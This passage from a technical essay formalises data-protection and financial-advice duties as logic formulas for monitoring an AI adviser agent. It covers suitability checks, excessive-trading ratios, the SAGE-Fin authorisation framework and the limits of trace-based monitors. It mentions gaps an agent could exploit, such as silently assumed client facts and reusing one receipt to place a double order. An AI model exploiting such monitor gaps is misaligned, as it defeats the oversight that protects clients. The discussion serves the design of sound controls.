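In 2023, Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, turned a similar set of rules into a policy that software can enforce in web applications. Their enforcer can block uses of data and trigger access, correction, erasure and notices to other organisations. They also added the right to correct inaccurate data and the special rules for sensitive data.

Their work exposed two mistakes in the earlier formulas. One let any user's consent justify the use of someone else's data. The other, in the formula for Article 21, let an organisation override a person's objection by claiming the same legal ground again. As printed, the Article 21 formula is also too strict, because it requires an earlier claim of legal grounds and so rejects every use that rests on consent alone. Experts in formal logic wrote these formulas, and each is only a line or two long.

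The enforcer attaches an identifier to each piece of data that a user enters and tracks it through the program's calculations. It can then identify whose data influenced an output without an error-prone search of the text for personal data. This method would be hard to apply to an AI agent. Once a language model has read a client's file, the file may influence anything the model writes in that session, so the enforcer would probably have to treat all later output as the client's data.

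The GDPR requires an organisation to act on a request for erasure "without undue delay" and within a month. Hublet and colleagues give two versions of the rule, one that requires immediate erasure and one that allows up to 30 days. They think the immediate version may be closer to the spirit of the law but leave the choice open. An enforcer can avoid the question of which delays are undue by erasing the data immediately, but a monitor that finds an erasure on day 20 has to determine whether that delay was undue.

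They estimated coverage from a public database of GDPR violations. As of May 2023, 66% of the recorded cases involved articles that they address at least in part. They describe this as a rough estimate of the maximum. The true share is likely to be well below it, because the list includes articles for which their system offers only a technical starting point, such as the duties to process data lawfully and to design systems with "appropriate" measures. The 66% also includes cases in which an organisation claimed a legal ground that the enforcer would have accepted but the regulator rejected. Among the provisions outside their approach, security of processing appeared in 22% of cases, data minimisation in 10% and storage limitation in 9%.

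### A specification that lawyers can check

Mistakes like those in the formulas for consent and objection are a reason to involve lawyers from the start. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, propose that a lawyer and an engineer write the specification together. They first agree on a list of events and document what each one means. Then they write the policy, and the engineer decides which events software can observe, suppress or cause. A tool then checks whether the policy is enforceable, and they revise it if it isn't.

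They tried the method on DAPRECO, the most extensive formal version of the GDPR, by converting its 966 formulas into MFOTL. Article 7(1) was a good test, because legal experts had helped to validate DAPRECO's version of it. The article requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In simplified form, the corrected formula for a use $e$ of personal data and a consent $c$ is

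$$\big(\mathit{processing}(e) \wedge \mathit{based\ on}(e,c) \wedge \mathsf{Once}\,\mathit{consent}(c)\big) \rightarrow \mathit{able\ to\ demonstrate}(c).$$

DAPRECO's version lacked the operator $\mathsf{Once}$, so the duty applied only if the person consented at the moment of processing. A shop that obtained consent on Monday and sent an advertisement on Tuesday would not have had to demonstrate that consent. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić suspect that the experts missed this because nobody had documented what the predicates meant and the notation for time was too complicated.

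Their own trial showed that the method helps engineers find errors, but it involved no legal experts, so it has not yet shown that lawyers can use the method. The last predicate in the corrected formula also depends on a legal judgement. The system itself reports that it is "able to demonstrate" consent, but a regulator may find the evidence inadequate.

They also left open how to adapt a general specification to a particular system, a problem that Degelo (2025) takes up in a master's thesis, *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language*. Lex is a language for writing readable legal rules, which software translates into MFOTL. Degelo's extension lets a firm keep a general version of a law and add a short description of how the law's events correspond to events in the firm's software. The case study applies part of the EU's ePrivacy Directive to Pretix, an open-source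 ticketing platform. For an adviser agent, the general rule might mention "use of personal data", and the firm's addition would list the tool calls that count as use. A lawyer could check the general rule once, but someone would still have to check the list for every new tool.

### The words that stop formalisation

In both laws, the difficult conditions usually come down to a few words.

| Wording | Source | What a program can check | What a person must decide |
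|---|---|---|---|
| "earliest feasible time" | HIPAA example | a reply within 30 days | whether an earlier reply was feasible |
| "believes" | HIPAA | whether someone recorded a belief | whether the hospital held that belief |
| "necessary" | GDPR, Article 5 | whether the data is on an approved list | whether the purpose requires the data |
| "without undue delay" | GDPR, Article 12 | erasure within 30 days | whether a shorter delay was undue |
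| "appropriate" measures | GDPR, Article 25 | whether particular measures are in place | whether they are good enough |

These words are hard to formalise for different reasons. "Feasible" and "necessary" depend on what would have happened otherwise, which a log does not record. For example, a log does not show whether the hospital could have replied on day 7 or whether the shop could have delivered the parcel without a telephone number. A belief is a state of mind, so a signed statement is evidence of it but not proof. Whether measures are "appropriate" depends on the design of the whole system, which cannot be judged from a single run.

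For delays, both laws combine a standard, which takes judgement to apply, with a rule that sets a fixed deadline. The monitor checks only the rule, so a hospital that always replies on day 29 will pass every automatic check, even if it could have replied on day 2.

Garg and colleagues keep "feasible" in the formula, so the auditor can see from the residual that the question is still open. Arfelt and colleagues replace "undue delay" with 30 days and reduce the legal grounds to a recorded claim, so their monitor may report no violations and give no sign that a legal question remains. Comparing the 17 fully automatic HIPAA clauses with the seven GDPR articles or the 66% of recorded cases would therefore be misleading.

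The GDPR formulas could keep the open questions too. For Article 6(1), the condition on legal grounds would become

$$\mathsf{Once}\,\big(\mathit{grounds}(u,d) \wedge \mathit{valid}(u,d)\big),$$

with $\mathit{valid}$ as a subjective predicate. An auditor using `reduce` would then receive a list of the claims that still needed a legal decision. An enforcer would have to hold each use of the data until somebody had made that decision, so a firm that wanted its agent to keep working would need to have its lawyers assess the common legal grounds in advance.

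## The suitability duty, clause by clause

D4, the adviser agent's duty to recommend only what is suitable, also depends on a vague word, but regulators have explained "suitable" in much more detail than "necessary" or "feasible". Part of their explanation concerns dates, amounts and documents that a monitor can read from a record.

### Whom the rules bind

*2111. Suitability*, a rule from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, binds brokerage firms and the people who work for them. The rule, last amended in June 2020, requires a "reasonable basis to believe" that a recommendation suits the customer, given what the broker has learned through reasonable diligence. It does not apply where Regulation Best Interest does, and that regulation now covers most recommendations to retail customers. Rule 2111 is still useful here because it breaks suitability into parts, and because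 FINRA uses the same measures of excessive trading in cases under the newer regulation.

Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU directive on markets in financial instruments, binds firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios, and Article 54 of a delegated regulation adds the details. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) summarises both as they stood on 30 September 2026. Article 25(2) requires the firm to obtain the necessary information about the client, and Article 54(8) bars any recommendation without it. In the US, FINRA's published answers on Rule 2111 allow a recommendation despite gaps if the broker still knows enough to have a reasonable basis for it. A blank field in a client's profile may therefore have to stop an agent in the EU but not one in the US.

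Kurz and colleagues note that, under Article 54(1), the firm remains responsible for the suitability assessment when a system carries it out. They add that guidance from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, already covers documentation, testing, change control and internal approval for advice algorithms. In the United States, FINRA (2025) included a section on generative AI in its annual oversight report. According to Rhodes and Kang, this was the first time the report offered considerations for supervising, testing and monitoring agents and recording what they do.

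Rule 2111 itself has no special provision for a recommendation written by a model. The test is what a firm or one of its staff had reason to believe. If an agent chose the fund, a supervisor will presumably ask who at the firm had a reasonable basis for that choice, and naming the model is unlikely to be an adequate answer.

### When the duty applies

As a formula, D4 is short:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall p.\ \mathit{recommend}(c,p) \rightarrow \mathit{suitable}(c,p).$$

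Even the left side requires some legal judgement, because FINRA does not define "recommendation" and decides by the circumstances of each case. Its answers imply that an agent that writes "You can keep these funds in your new account" is only describing what the firm allows, while one that writes "I would keep these funds" has recommended holding them. A labeller could easily confuse the two, but the duty applies to the second even though no order follows. A suggestion to buy shares in high-dividend companies also counts as a recommendation, although it names no product, so $p$ has to range over strategies as well as products.

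The duty's timing is easier to monitor, because FINRA judges a recommendation by the circumstances when the broker made it. Later losses or profits don't change whether it was suitable, and the broker normally has no duty to keep watching the investment. A breach of D4 therefore happens at one step and cannot be undone, which makes D4 a safety property. An enforcer could block the recommendation at that step if it could evaluate $\mathit{suitable}$.

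### Eight conditions

FINRA divides suitability into three obligations. The broker must understand the product and have reason to think that it suits at least some investors. The product must also suit the particular customer. A series of recommended transactions must not be excessive taken together, even if each would be suitable alone. EU rules also require a report that explains to the client why the advice is suitable. ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on suitability* (2019) covers both the assessment and the report.

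The following table turns these requirements into checks that the adviser agent's firm could run. The rules do not prescribe most of them.

| Condition | Proposition or calculation | Data source | What a monitor settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile obtained and current | required fields filled; client asked to verify them within the past 36 months | profile service | that the answers exist and how old they are, but not whether they are still true |
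| Product understood | product on the approved list; agent has retrieved its current documents | product database, tool-call log | listing and retrieval, but not understanding |
| Loss capacity | loss in a stress scenario ≤ what the client can afford to lose | profile, product data | the comparison, but not the choice of scenario or limit |
| Horizon | accessible money after the order ≥ money needed before the product pays out | profile, contract terms | fully for a fixed lock-up, but not for a product whose price varies |
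| Risk tolerance | product's risk class ≤ client's risk class | product database, questionnaire | the comparison, but not either classification |
| Concentration | holding after the order ÷ total investments ≤ the firm's limit | account records, client's statements about other holdings | the percentage, but not whether the limit suits this client |
| Excessive trading | turnover and cost-to-equity ratio below chosen thresholds | order and fee records | the ratios, but not whether the trading was excessive |
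| Report given | report delivered before the order | delivery log | delivery, but not whether the explanation is adequate |

The 36 months in the first row come from a US record-keeping rule. As FINRA explains, a broker must send individual customers their account record for verification within 30 days of opening the account and then at least every 36 months. But brokers must also consider anything relevant that the customer tells them in connection with a recommendation. If a customer writes "My brother is ill and I may have to help him out", a profile from last month still passes the check, although the customer may now need the money sooner. The labeller has to recognise that the message affects the profile.

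An experiment by Kurz and colleagues shows what can happen when a client's profile is incomplete. They invented four client mandates and simulated eight investment decisions, using real exchange rates and bond yields. When they withheld the clients' liabilities from the program that chose the investments, two of its choices violated the clients' liquidity requirements. The program had optimised correctly for the information it received. A monitor that used the same incomplete profile would have approved both choices.

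Kurz and colleagues also warn that an agent may silently fill a gap with a default it learned in training. FINRA forbids brokers from making assumptions about information a customer declines to give. This prohibition is one of the easier parts of D4 to check. The firm can require the agent to list the client facts behind each recommendation, and the monitor can compare them with the attested fields in the profile. If the agent lists "owns her home" and no such field exists, the enforcer can refuse the recommendation. The check won't catch an assumption that the agent used but did not list.

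Understanding is harder to check. FINRA requires the individual broker to understand a product's risks and rewards, even if the firm's product committee has approved it. An agent's log can prove that the model received the fund's documents, but not that it interpreted them correctly. Tests before deployment would provide better evidence, for example questions about how each product behaves when interest rates rise. A monitor could then check that the model version in use is the one that passed.

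The risk-class comparison may also reject suitable advice. FINRA allows a broker to judge a recommendation against the customer's whole portfolio if the customer agrees and the broker knows what else the customer owns. A small holding of volatile shares may then suit a cautious customer who keeps everything else in government bonds. The comparison would flag the shares, so a failure should lead to a review unless the customer has asked for every investment to stay within the limit.

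### A client who needs her money in 18 months

Consider an invented client who is 68 and has 200,000 in savings. She needs all of it in 18 months to buy a flat. The agent proposes to put 50,000 into a property fund that allows no withdrawals for five years. The horizon check is

$$\mathit{accessible}(c) - \mathit{amount} \;\geq\; \mathit{needed}(c,\,\mathit{lockup}(p)),$$

where the right side is the money she needs before the lock-up ends. After the order she could reach 150,000, but she needs 200,000 within the 60 months. The inequality is false, and neither a high expected return nor a low risk class can make up for it. The monitor can refuse the recommendation without asking anyone, provided that the profile is correct.

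The profile has to record an amount as well as a date. If she needed only 50,000 in 18 months, an order of 120,000 would leave her with 80,000, and the check would pass. Passing would show that she can pay her bill, but not that a 68-year-old should lock up 60% of her savings for five years.

The horizon check is less decisive if the fund allows early withdrawal for a 3% fee. The client could then withdraw an investment of 50,000 early by paying 1,500. FINRA describes liquidity needs as the need to turn investments into cash without a significant loss of value or "significant costs or penalties", so someone has to decide whether 1,500 is significant for this client.

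The agent next compares two funds that she could sell on any day. Both are within her permitted risk class and pass the other checks in the table.

| | Money market fund | Short-term bond fund |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return a year | 2% | 3.5% |
| Expected gain on 200,000 over 18 months | 6,000 | 10,500 |
| Result in the firm's stress scenario | no loss | loss of 8,000 |

The bond fund offers an expected 4,500 more but could leave her 8,000 short. The firm could score each fund as its expected gain minus $\lambda$ times its loss in the stress scenario. The scores are equal when

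$$10{,}500 - 8{,}000\lambda = 6{,}000, \qquad \text{so}\quad \lambda = 0.5625.$$

The bond fund scores higher with a smaller $\lambda$, and the money market fund scores higher with a larger one. A program can calculate the scores for a given $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ represents how much a shortfall matters to her. If the seller of the flat won't lower the price and she has no other money, losing 8,000 may prevent her from buying it. If her daughter has offered to cover any gap, the loss may hardly matter. Under Rule 2111, this weighting depends on the facts of each case.

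D4 may not require the firm to choose between them, because both funds may be suitable. FINRA does not require brokers to recommend the cheapest suitable product, as long as they do not put their own interests first. The ESMA guidance that Kurz and colleagues describe also calls for a review of products that cost more than equivalent ones, but someone has to decide which products are equivalent.

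### Models that get the arithmetic wrong

Language models also make mistakes in the part of advice that needs no judgement. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) used a program to check whether recommended orders could be carried out within fixed constraints. The checks included whether the orders exceeded the available cash, broke a concentration limit, incurred avoidable fees or relied on facts missing from the scenario.

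The fee was \$2.50 for each \$1,000 or part of \$1,000 in an order. If an adviser invests \$900 in one order, the fee is \$2.50. If it splits the money into two orders of \$450, it pays \$2.50 on each, or \$5 in total. The program also rejected orders below \$250, because the fee would be more than 1% of the order's value.

Barbieri and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, without tools, on 24 scenarios with amounts near these boundaries. They ran each scenario three times per prompt type and reported the share of runs without a violation.

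| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 60% | 53% |
| Task and the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| Task and the fee arithmetic already done | 100% | 99% |

Stating the rules made almost no difference, while supplying the arithmetic removed nearly every failure. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the failures came mainly from computation rather than judgement. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5, because all its invalid runs involved split orders or orders that were too small. It is weaker for Claude Opus 4.8, which mostly failed by returning no amounts, as it did in 30 of its runs with the basic prompt, rather than by calculating them wrongly. It stopped doing so when it received the arithmetic, which suggests that the calculation was the obstacle.

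However, the study could not have found many failures of judgement, because its constraints cover fees, cash and portfolio limits but not a client's age, plans or attitude to risk. An order to put the 68-year-old's savings into a single-country share fund could pass if it met those constraints. The result is therefore a good reason to move calculations such as the horizon check into ordinary code, but it provides little evidence of how well models assess suitability.

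A firm that evaluates an agent by checking whether it picks the same investments as a trusted adviser can miss orders that break a constraint, as another test in the study shows. Barbieri and colleagues built five artificial advisers and ran each five times on 120 scenarios. The one that agreed most with the reference recommendations, at 94%, broke a constraint in 42% of its runs because it chose the right investments but split the orders.

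They argue that their checks are the operational requirements themselves, not proxies, so an adviser that learns to pass them has learned to act correctly. This is convincing for a cash limit, since nobody can spend money that isn't there, but less so for their rule that no investment theme may exceed 20% of a portfolio. An adviser can keep every theme at 19% and still recommend a portfolio far too risky for the client.

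### Excessive trading as a proxy

Excessive trading is the part of suitability for which regulators and courts have come closest to numbers. They use two ratios, which FINRA defines in its answers on Rule 2111:

$$\text{turnover} = \frac{\text{total purchases}}{\text{average monthly investment}}, \qquad \text{cost-to-equity} = \frac{\text{commissions and other expenses}}{\text{average net equity}}.$$

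The average monthly investment is the mean of the month-end amounts, excluding borrowed money. The second ratio is the return that an account must earn to cover its costs. Regulators usually state both ratios per year.

Suppose the agent persuades the 68-year-old to move her 200,000 from one fund to another seven times in a year, at a cost of 2,000 each time. Ignoring price changes, her purchases total 1,400,000, so her turnover is 7. Her costs total 14,000, so her cost-to-equity ratio is 7%.

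FINRA's answers collect the thresholds from earlier decisions. A turnover between three and six may lead to liability, and one above six creates a presumption of excessive trading. A cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7% has been enough to indicate excessive trading, and FINRA describes a ratio above 12% as very strong evidence of it. The website of Lufrano Law, a law firm, gives 20% as the usual signal under FINRA guidance. The text of Rule 2111 contains none of these figures and states that "No single test defines excessive activity". In the example, the turnover of 7 creates a presumption against the broker, but the cost ratio of 7% is below every cited threshold.

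A firm that turns these figures into a monitor is using a proxy for suitability. The following invented cases show how a threshold can flag suitable conduct and miss unsuitable conduct.

| Check | Case it wrongly flags | Case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover above 6 | A client keeps 100,000 in one-month Treasury bills and renews them every month without commission. Turnover is 12 and the trading costs nothing. | The agent moves a client's 100,000 between funds twice a year, paying a 5% entry charge each time. Turnover is only 2, but the charges take 10% a year. |
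| Cost-to-equity above 12% | In January a client sells shares for 300,000 to buy a flat, pays 3,000 in commission and leaves 10,000 in the account. One sale gives a ratio of 30% for the year. | The agent makes four switches a year for a client whose bond funds earn 3%. They cost 8% a year, so she is almost certain to lose money. |

If the monitor required both ratios to be high, it would clear the two harmless cases, because the Treasury bills cost nothing to renew and the sale of the shares involved no purchases. But it would still miss the two harmful cases, which exceed neither threshold. Lowering the cost threshold to 8.7% would catch the first. The second shows why the rule refers to the customer's profile, since a cost of 8% may be bearable for an investor with good reason to expect a 15% return, but not for one who expects 3%.

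The calculation also needs a minimum period. If a new client invests 200,000 on the first day, purchases after one month equal the average investment, so the turnover is 1, or 12 as a yearly rate. Without an adjustment for the initial investment, the monitor would flag every new client who invested everything at once.

The rule covers a series of transactions, so the monitor must add up purchases over the whole client relationship. If it reset with each session, seven switches in seven conversations would look like seven isolated orders. The rule applies only to transactions that the broker recommended, so the trace needs an attested field to distinguish them from transactions that were the client's own idea.

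FINRA's question-and-answer guidance still limits the duty to brokers who control the customer's account, formally or in practice, but the current text of Rule 2111 has no such condition. A firm that built its monitor from that guidance alone would wrongly exempt clients who decide for themselves whether to follow the agent's recommendations.

### What a firm gains from a proxy

Even a rough threshold can be useful. Orrick (2026), a law firm, describes a June 2026 settlement in which FINRA found that the founders of a small brokerage had recommended a trading strategy so expensive that customers could hardly make a profit. Annual cost-to-equity ratios reached 111%, and turnover reached 17.33. Customers paid about \$2 million in commissions and trading costs and lost about \$2.7 million. One account, according to figures carried by Business Wire, had a cost-to-equity ratio of more than 69%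 and lost more than \$345,000. The alleged misconduct lasted more than five years. A monitor with any of the thresholds above would have flagged these accounts.

According to Orrick, FINRA also faulted the firm's supervisors for not considering the two ratios or using the exception reports available to them. In its guidance on detecting excessive trading, FINRA asks firms whether they give supervisors tools to identify accounts with high ratios. Adopting the ratios as a proxy therefore helps a firm meet its duty to supervise and find unsuitable trading early. It also helps the firm treat similar accounts alike. An enforcer can calculate what the ratios would be after a proposed order and hold the order if either ratio would cross its threshold.

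The ratios can't establish churning on their own, because churning requires intent to defraud or reckless disregard for the customer's interests as well as excessive trading, according to a FINRA statement in InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning*. Two brokers may produce the same ratios, one through bad judgement and the other through fraud.

Ratios below the threshold give a firm little legal protection, because no single test defines excessive trading and a regulator can still find a breach. FINRA also says that documentation does not cure an unsuitable recommendation, and Rule 2111 prevents brokers from disclaiming their responsibilities. A stored verdict of "no violation" is evidence that the firm checked, and it may help show that its supervision was reasonable, but it does not prove that the advice was suitable. An alarm that nobody followed up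 could strengthen the case against the firm.

Legal protection comes from the rule itself. Rule 2111 excludes certain educational material, such as a general model for dividing money between shares, bonds and cash, if the material meets listed conditions and recommends no particular security. A firm can automatically check whether the material names a security, but it needs an expert to judge another condition, that the model rests on generally accepted investment theory. The rule also relaxes the customer-specific duty for large institutions that say they exercise independent judgement. Vendors once sold certificates meant to document this exception. FINRA had approved none of them and warned that using one gave no safe harbour. A firm that buys a suitability monitor should expect no safe harbour from it either, unless its regulator has said otherwise.

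### SAGE-Fin

The checks for D4 must also apply to the exact order the agent places. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this called SAGE-Fin, based on the observation that an agent can have correct information and still lack permission to act on it. For example, a market report may be accurate, but turning it into a personal recommendation requires a suitability check that the report doesn't provide.

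SAGE-Fin turns each proposed answer, order or policy change into a structured request. A registry lists the evidence required for each type of request, such as a current price, an account record or the user's authorisation. If an item is missing or out of date, SAGE-Fin records it as "coverage debt", which can block the action or restrict it to a less consequential one, such as a simulated trade. When nothing essential is missing, a trusted component can issue a receipt for that exact request. The order system accepts only receipts issued for execution, so a record that the firm has reserved money for a trade can't serve as permission to trade.

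The software also checks the conditions again when the agent uses the receipt. Suppose on Monday the firm assesses a two-year bond as suitable for a client who needs her money in three years. On Tuesday she tells the agent she needs it in 18 months. If the receipt's conditions include her time horizon and the labeller records the change, the order system will reject Monday's receipt, even though the bond and the amount are the same.

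Coverage debt, like the residual formula that `reduce` gives to an auditor, lists what remains open. For D4, however, "suitability assessed" would itself be one of the required items. Someone still has to make that assessment, and SAGE-Fin only ensures that the order doesn't proceed without it. Tang and colleagues say the framework does not certify legal compliance.

Tang and colleagues tested SAGE-Fin on 616 cases they had written themselves. A prototype made the same decision as the reference version in all 616. This is good evidence that the two implementations agree, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure accuracy, because they developed the rules and the expected answers together. A version without the second check, which checked conditions only when issuing a receipt, approved 61 of the 587 requests that the full version rejected.

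The part of SAGE-Fin that controls answers to customers has also run on a digital-asset platform. An operational team that had not built it reviewed it favourably, but Tang and colleagues could not publish figures on errors or prevented failures. The part that controls orders is still a prototype and does not yet stop an agent from using the same valid receipt twice. An agent permitted to invest 50,000 could therefore place the order twice and invest 100,000, unless another condition, such as a limit on the client's position, blocked the second order.

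## Why the observable record does not settle best interest

D5, the duty to act in the client's best interest, requires more than suitability (D4). If two funds are both suitable for a client, an adviser that picks the one with the higher commission has met D4 but may have broken D5. The United States and England both have best-interest duties in force, but neither defines "best interest".

### Two laws without a definition

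The US duty for brokers comes from the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission. When a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest at that time, without placing its own interest ahead. It satisfies this general duty by meeting four component duties:

- Disclosure: before or together with the recommendation, the broker tells the customer in writing about material fees, conflicts of interest and limits on what it may recommend.
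- Care: the broker understands the product and has a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest and does not put the broker's interest first.
- Conflicts: the firm enforces written policies that disclose or eliminate conflicts, reduce the incentives of individual staff, and abolish sales contests and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period.
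- Compliance: the firm enforces written policies designed to achieve compliance with the whole regulation.

The SEC declined some commenters' requests to define "best interest" in the rule, because whether a recommendation meets the care duty depends on the particular recommendation and customer and is "not susceptible to a bright line test". The assessment is objective and, as with suitability, does not depend on later results. A broker may recommend a more expensive product that pays the broker more if it has a reasonable basis to believe the product is in the customer's best interest.

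In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions made for people who cannot make them themselves. According to its explanatory notes, the Act does not define "best interests" because it covers such a wide range of acts and decisions. Section 4 instead lists what the decision-maker must do.

| Section 4 | What a record can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Consider whether and when the person will regain capacity | a dated forecast | whether the forecast was sound |
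| Encourage the person to take part, as far as practicable | that somebody asked the person | whether more was practicable |
| Consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values | that somebody retrieved a written statement | how much the statement should count |
| Take into account the views of carers, attorneys and anyone the person named | that a consultation took place | whether it influenced the decision |
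| For life-sustaining treatment, not be motivated by a desire to bring about death | almost nothing | the motive |

Anyone other than a court complies if they take these steps and then reasonably believe the decision is in the person's best interests. The US care duty likewise depends on a "reasonable basis to believe". Under both laws, a monitor would therefore have to assess the decision-maker's information and reasoning as well as the decision.

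### The formula is the easy part

D5 has the same form as D4:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall p.\ \mathit{recommend}(c,p) \rightarrow \mathit{best\ interest}(c,p).$$

The formula works as logic, and for any one client and product its automaton has only two states. The problem is the proposition on the right, because every run would comply if the labeller marked that proposition true at every step.

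Replacing the proposition with the regulation's four components helps a little. The disclosure duty becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall c\,\forall p.\ \mathit{recommend}(c,p) \rightarrow \mathsf{Once}\ \mathit{conflicts\ disclosed}(c,p),$$

which a monitor can check in the same way as D2. It is also stricter than D2, because the disclosure must come no later than the recommendation, not just before the order. The eight-step run at the beginning would therefore breach the US rule, unless the client had received the disclosure earlier, for example on opening the account.

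The conflict and compliance duties concern the firm's policies, which do not appear in any run's trace. That leaves the care duty to check, including its ban on putting the broker's interest first. Disclosure can't substitute for meeting this duty, since the SEC states that disclosure alone cannot satisfy the regulation. There are four reasons to think that no record could settle whether the care duty was met.

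### Two situations with the same trace

Let $s$ be a complete situation, including facts that nobody recorded. Let $\mathrm{obs}(s)$ be the trace it leaves, and let $D(s)$ be true if the adviser kept its duty. Suppose there are two situations with

$$\mathrm{obs}(s_1) = \mathrm{obs}(s_2) \quad\text{but}\quad D(s_1) \neq D(s_2).$$

A monitor reads only the trace, so it gives the same verdict in both situations and is wrong in one of them. Randomising the verdict doesn't help. If the monitor reports "compliant" with probability $q$ on this trace, it errs with probability $1-q$ in the compliant situation and $q$ in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1. A better labeller doesn't help either, because the raw record is the same in both situations.

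The reasoning is valid, so the only premise worth disputing is that such pairs exist. Suppose two clients have identical profiles and write identical messages, and the agent recommends the same five-year property fund to both. One of them has a debt of 40,000 due next year and has told nobody. The fund turns out badly for that client, so the two cases look like such a pair.

But under both laws, the adviser's duty depends on what it knew or should have found out. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* limits "relevant circumstances" to those the decision-maker is aware of and could reasonably regard as relevant. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations, which has no legal force, says a broker should update a customer's profile if it has reason to believe something has changed, such as a divorce or the birth of a child. It also says the broker should generally decline to make a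 recommendation until it has obtained any missing information.

The hidden debt affects the outcome but not whether the adviser met its duty. If nothing in the conversation pointed to a debt, the adviser met its duty to both clients. If both wrote "I still have to answer the bank's letter" and the adviser did not follow this up, it may have failed both of them, including the one without a debt.

Later market losses don't create such pairs either. Kurz and colleagues applied actual 2022 exchange rates and bond yields to the choices their simulated program had made. The clients did worse than they would have with a reference service, although the choices had met the forecast benchmarks when the program made them. Under the SEC's approach, only the situation at the time of the recommendation counts.

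Let $K(s)$ be the information that the adviser had or should have obtained in situation $s$. If the duty depends only on $K(s)$, and the trace determines $K(s)$, then two situations with the same trace cannot differ in compliance.

The second condition often fails because the relevant adviser is the firm, and the trace covers only its agent. Suppose the agent recommends Fund A while the firm's product committee knows the fund is about to close. If the committee didn't know, the recommendation would be much easier to defend, but the agent's trace would look the same. Adding the committee's decisions to the record solves this case, but not one where the firm learned of the closure in an unrecorded phone call.

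The identical-trace argument is decisive only where the firm had relevant information that the record omits, and better recording makes such cases rarer. But even a complete record would guarantee only that each trace has a correct verdict. It would not provide a procedure for computing that verdict, and what the firm "should have found out" is itself a standard.

### The options the client never saw

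The word "best" also implies a comparison, and a trace that contains only the recommended fund does not show what else the agent could have recommended. The SEC's staff consider comparison a key part of the care duty. They think the comparison should begin before the broker has decided what to recommend, and that comparing different share classes of a single fund is unlikely to be enough.

The firm's product system can record the alternatives by writing the list of available funds into the trace, with each fund's costs and risks. A formula of the same form as D1 can then forbid any recommendation before the agent has retrieved the list. Here is an invented list for a client who is saving for ten years.

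| Fund | Expected annual return after all costs | Loss in the stress scenario | Commission to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 18% | 1.5% |
| B | 4.3% | 18% | 0.2% |
| C | 3.1% | 6% | 0.2% |

A program can now reject any fund that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. If $x_i(p)$ is the score of fund $p$ on criterion $i$ from the client's point of view, it rejects $p$ when

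$$\exists q:\ \big(\forall i.\ x_i(q) \geq x_i(p)\big) \wedge \big(\exists i.\ x_i(q) > x_i(p)\big).$$

Fund B has the same stress loss as Fund A and a higher return, so the program rejects Fund A. That rejection is useful because Fund A is the fund the firm would most like to sell.

The program can't choose between B and C because the choice depends on how much a large loss would matter to this client, as it did with the two funds for the 68-year-old in the discussion of suitability. The law may also require the firm to recommend neither, even if one ranks first. According to the SEC's staff, the "most appropriate" product on a limited menu may still not be in the customer's best interest, in which case the broker must not recommend it.

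The result also depends on which funds are on the list. If Fund B were missing, Fund A would pass. Somebody has to choose which funds to compare, and a firm should not leave that choice to the agent. The staff do not expect a broker with a very large range of products to evaluate every one, only enough to support a reasonable belief.

Weighing conflicting goals is even harder outside finance. Suppose a man with dementia wrote years ago that he wanted to stay in his own home, and his daughter, who holds his power of attorney, believes he would be safer in residential care. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider both his statement and her view. It doesn't specify how much weight to give each, and a complete record of the consultation wouldn't settle that either.

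Kurz and colleagues propose to write the weights down. Their program maximises a weighted combination of value to the client and value to the wealth manager, subject to legal and contractual constraints. They argue that the manager's interests shape the service anyway, and that stating them lets a reviewer see the trade-off. In six of their eight simulated decisions, the program chose a higher tier of service than was best for the client. Those clients each lost between €1,178 and €2,264 in the study's measure of client value, while the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381.

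Recording the weights lets a program check that a choice follows from them. In the same simulation, passing on the wrong weights changed four choices that still satisfied every constraint, so a monitor that checked only the constraints would have missed all four. But Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need justification. If the US rule applied, a broker would struggle to defend a choice that reduced the client's value to raise its own. The record would show such a choice clearly, but only because someone had already decided how to measure value to the client.

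### Whether the commission made the difference

Suppose the firm offers only Funds B and C, an honest adviser might recommend either, and C now pays the higher commission. The agent recommends C. It may have chosen C because the client fears losses or because of the commission, and the trace could be the same in both cases. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, since the agent wrote it. If loyalty depends on the agent's reasons and the trace does not reveal them, no monitor can check loyalty.

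The first premise is weaker than it looks, at least in US law. In its 2018 proposal, the SEC said a broker would breach the rule if its own interest "predominantly motivated" a recommendation. Many commenters objected that this would require an inquiry into intent, and the SEC removed the wording. The final rule defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a broker, "consciously or unconsciously", to make a recommendation that is not disinterested, so a regulator need not prove a motive. By contrast, the English clause on life-sustaining treatment is explicitly about motive.

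The second premise is true of a single trace but not of several. A firm can't rerun a conversation with a human adviser under a different commission, but it can do this with an agent. Let $\mathit{client}(t)$ be everything in run $t$ that bears on the client's interest, and $\mathit{rec}(t)$ the recommendation. For an agent that always gives the same answer to the same input, loyalty would require

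$$\forall t\,\forall t'.\ \mathit{client}(t) = \mathit{client}(t') \rightarrow \mathit{rec}(t) = \mathit{rec}(t'),$$

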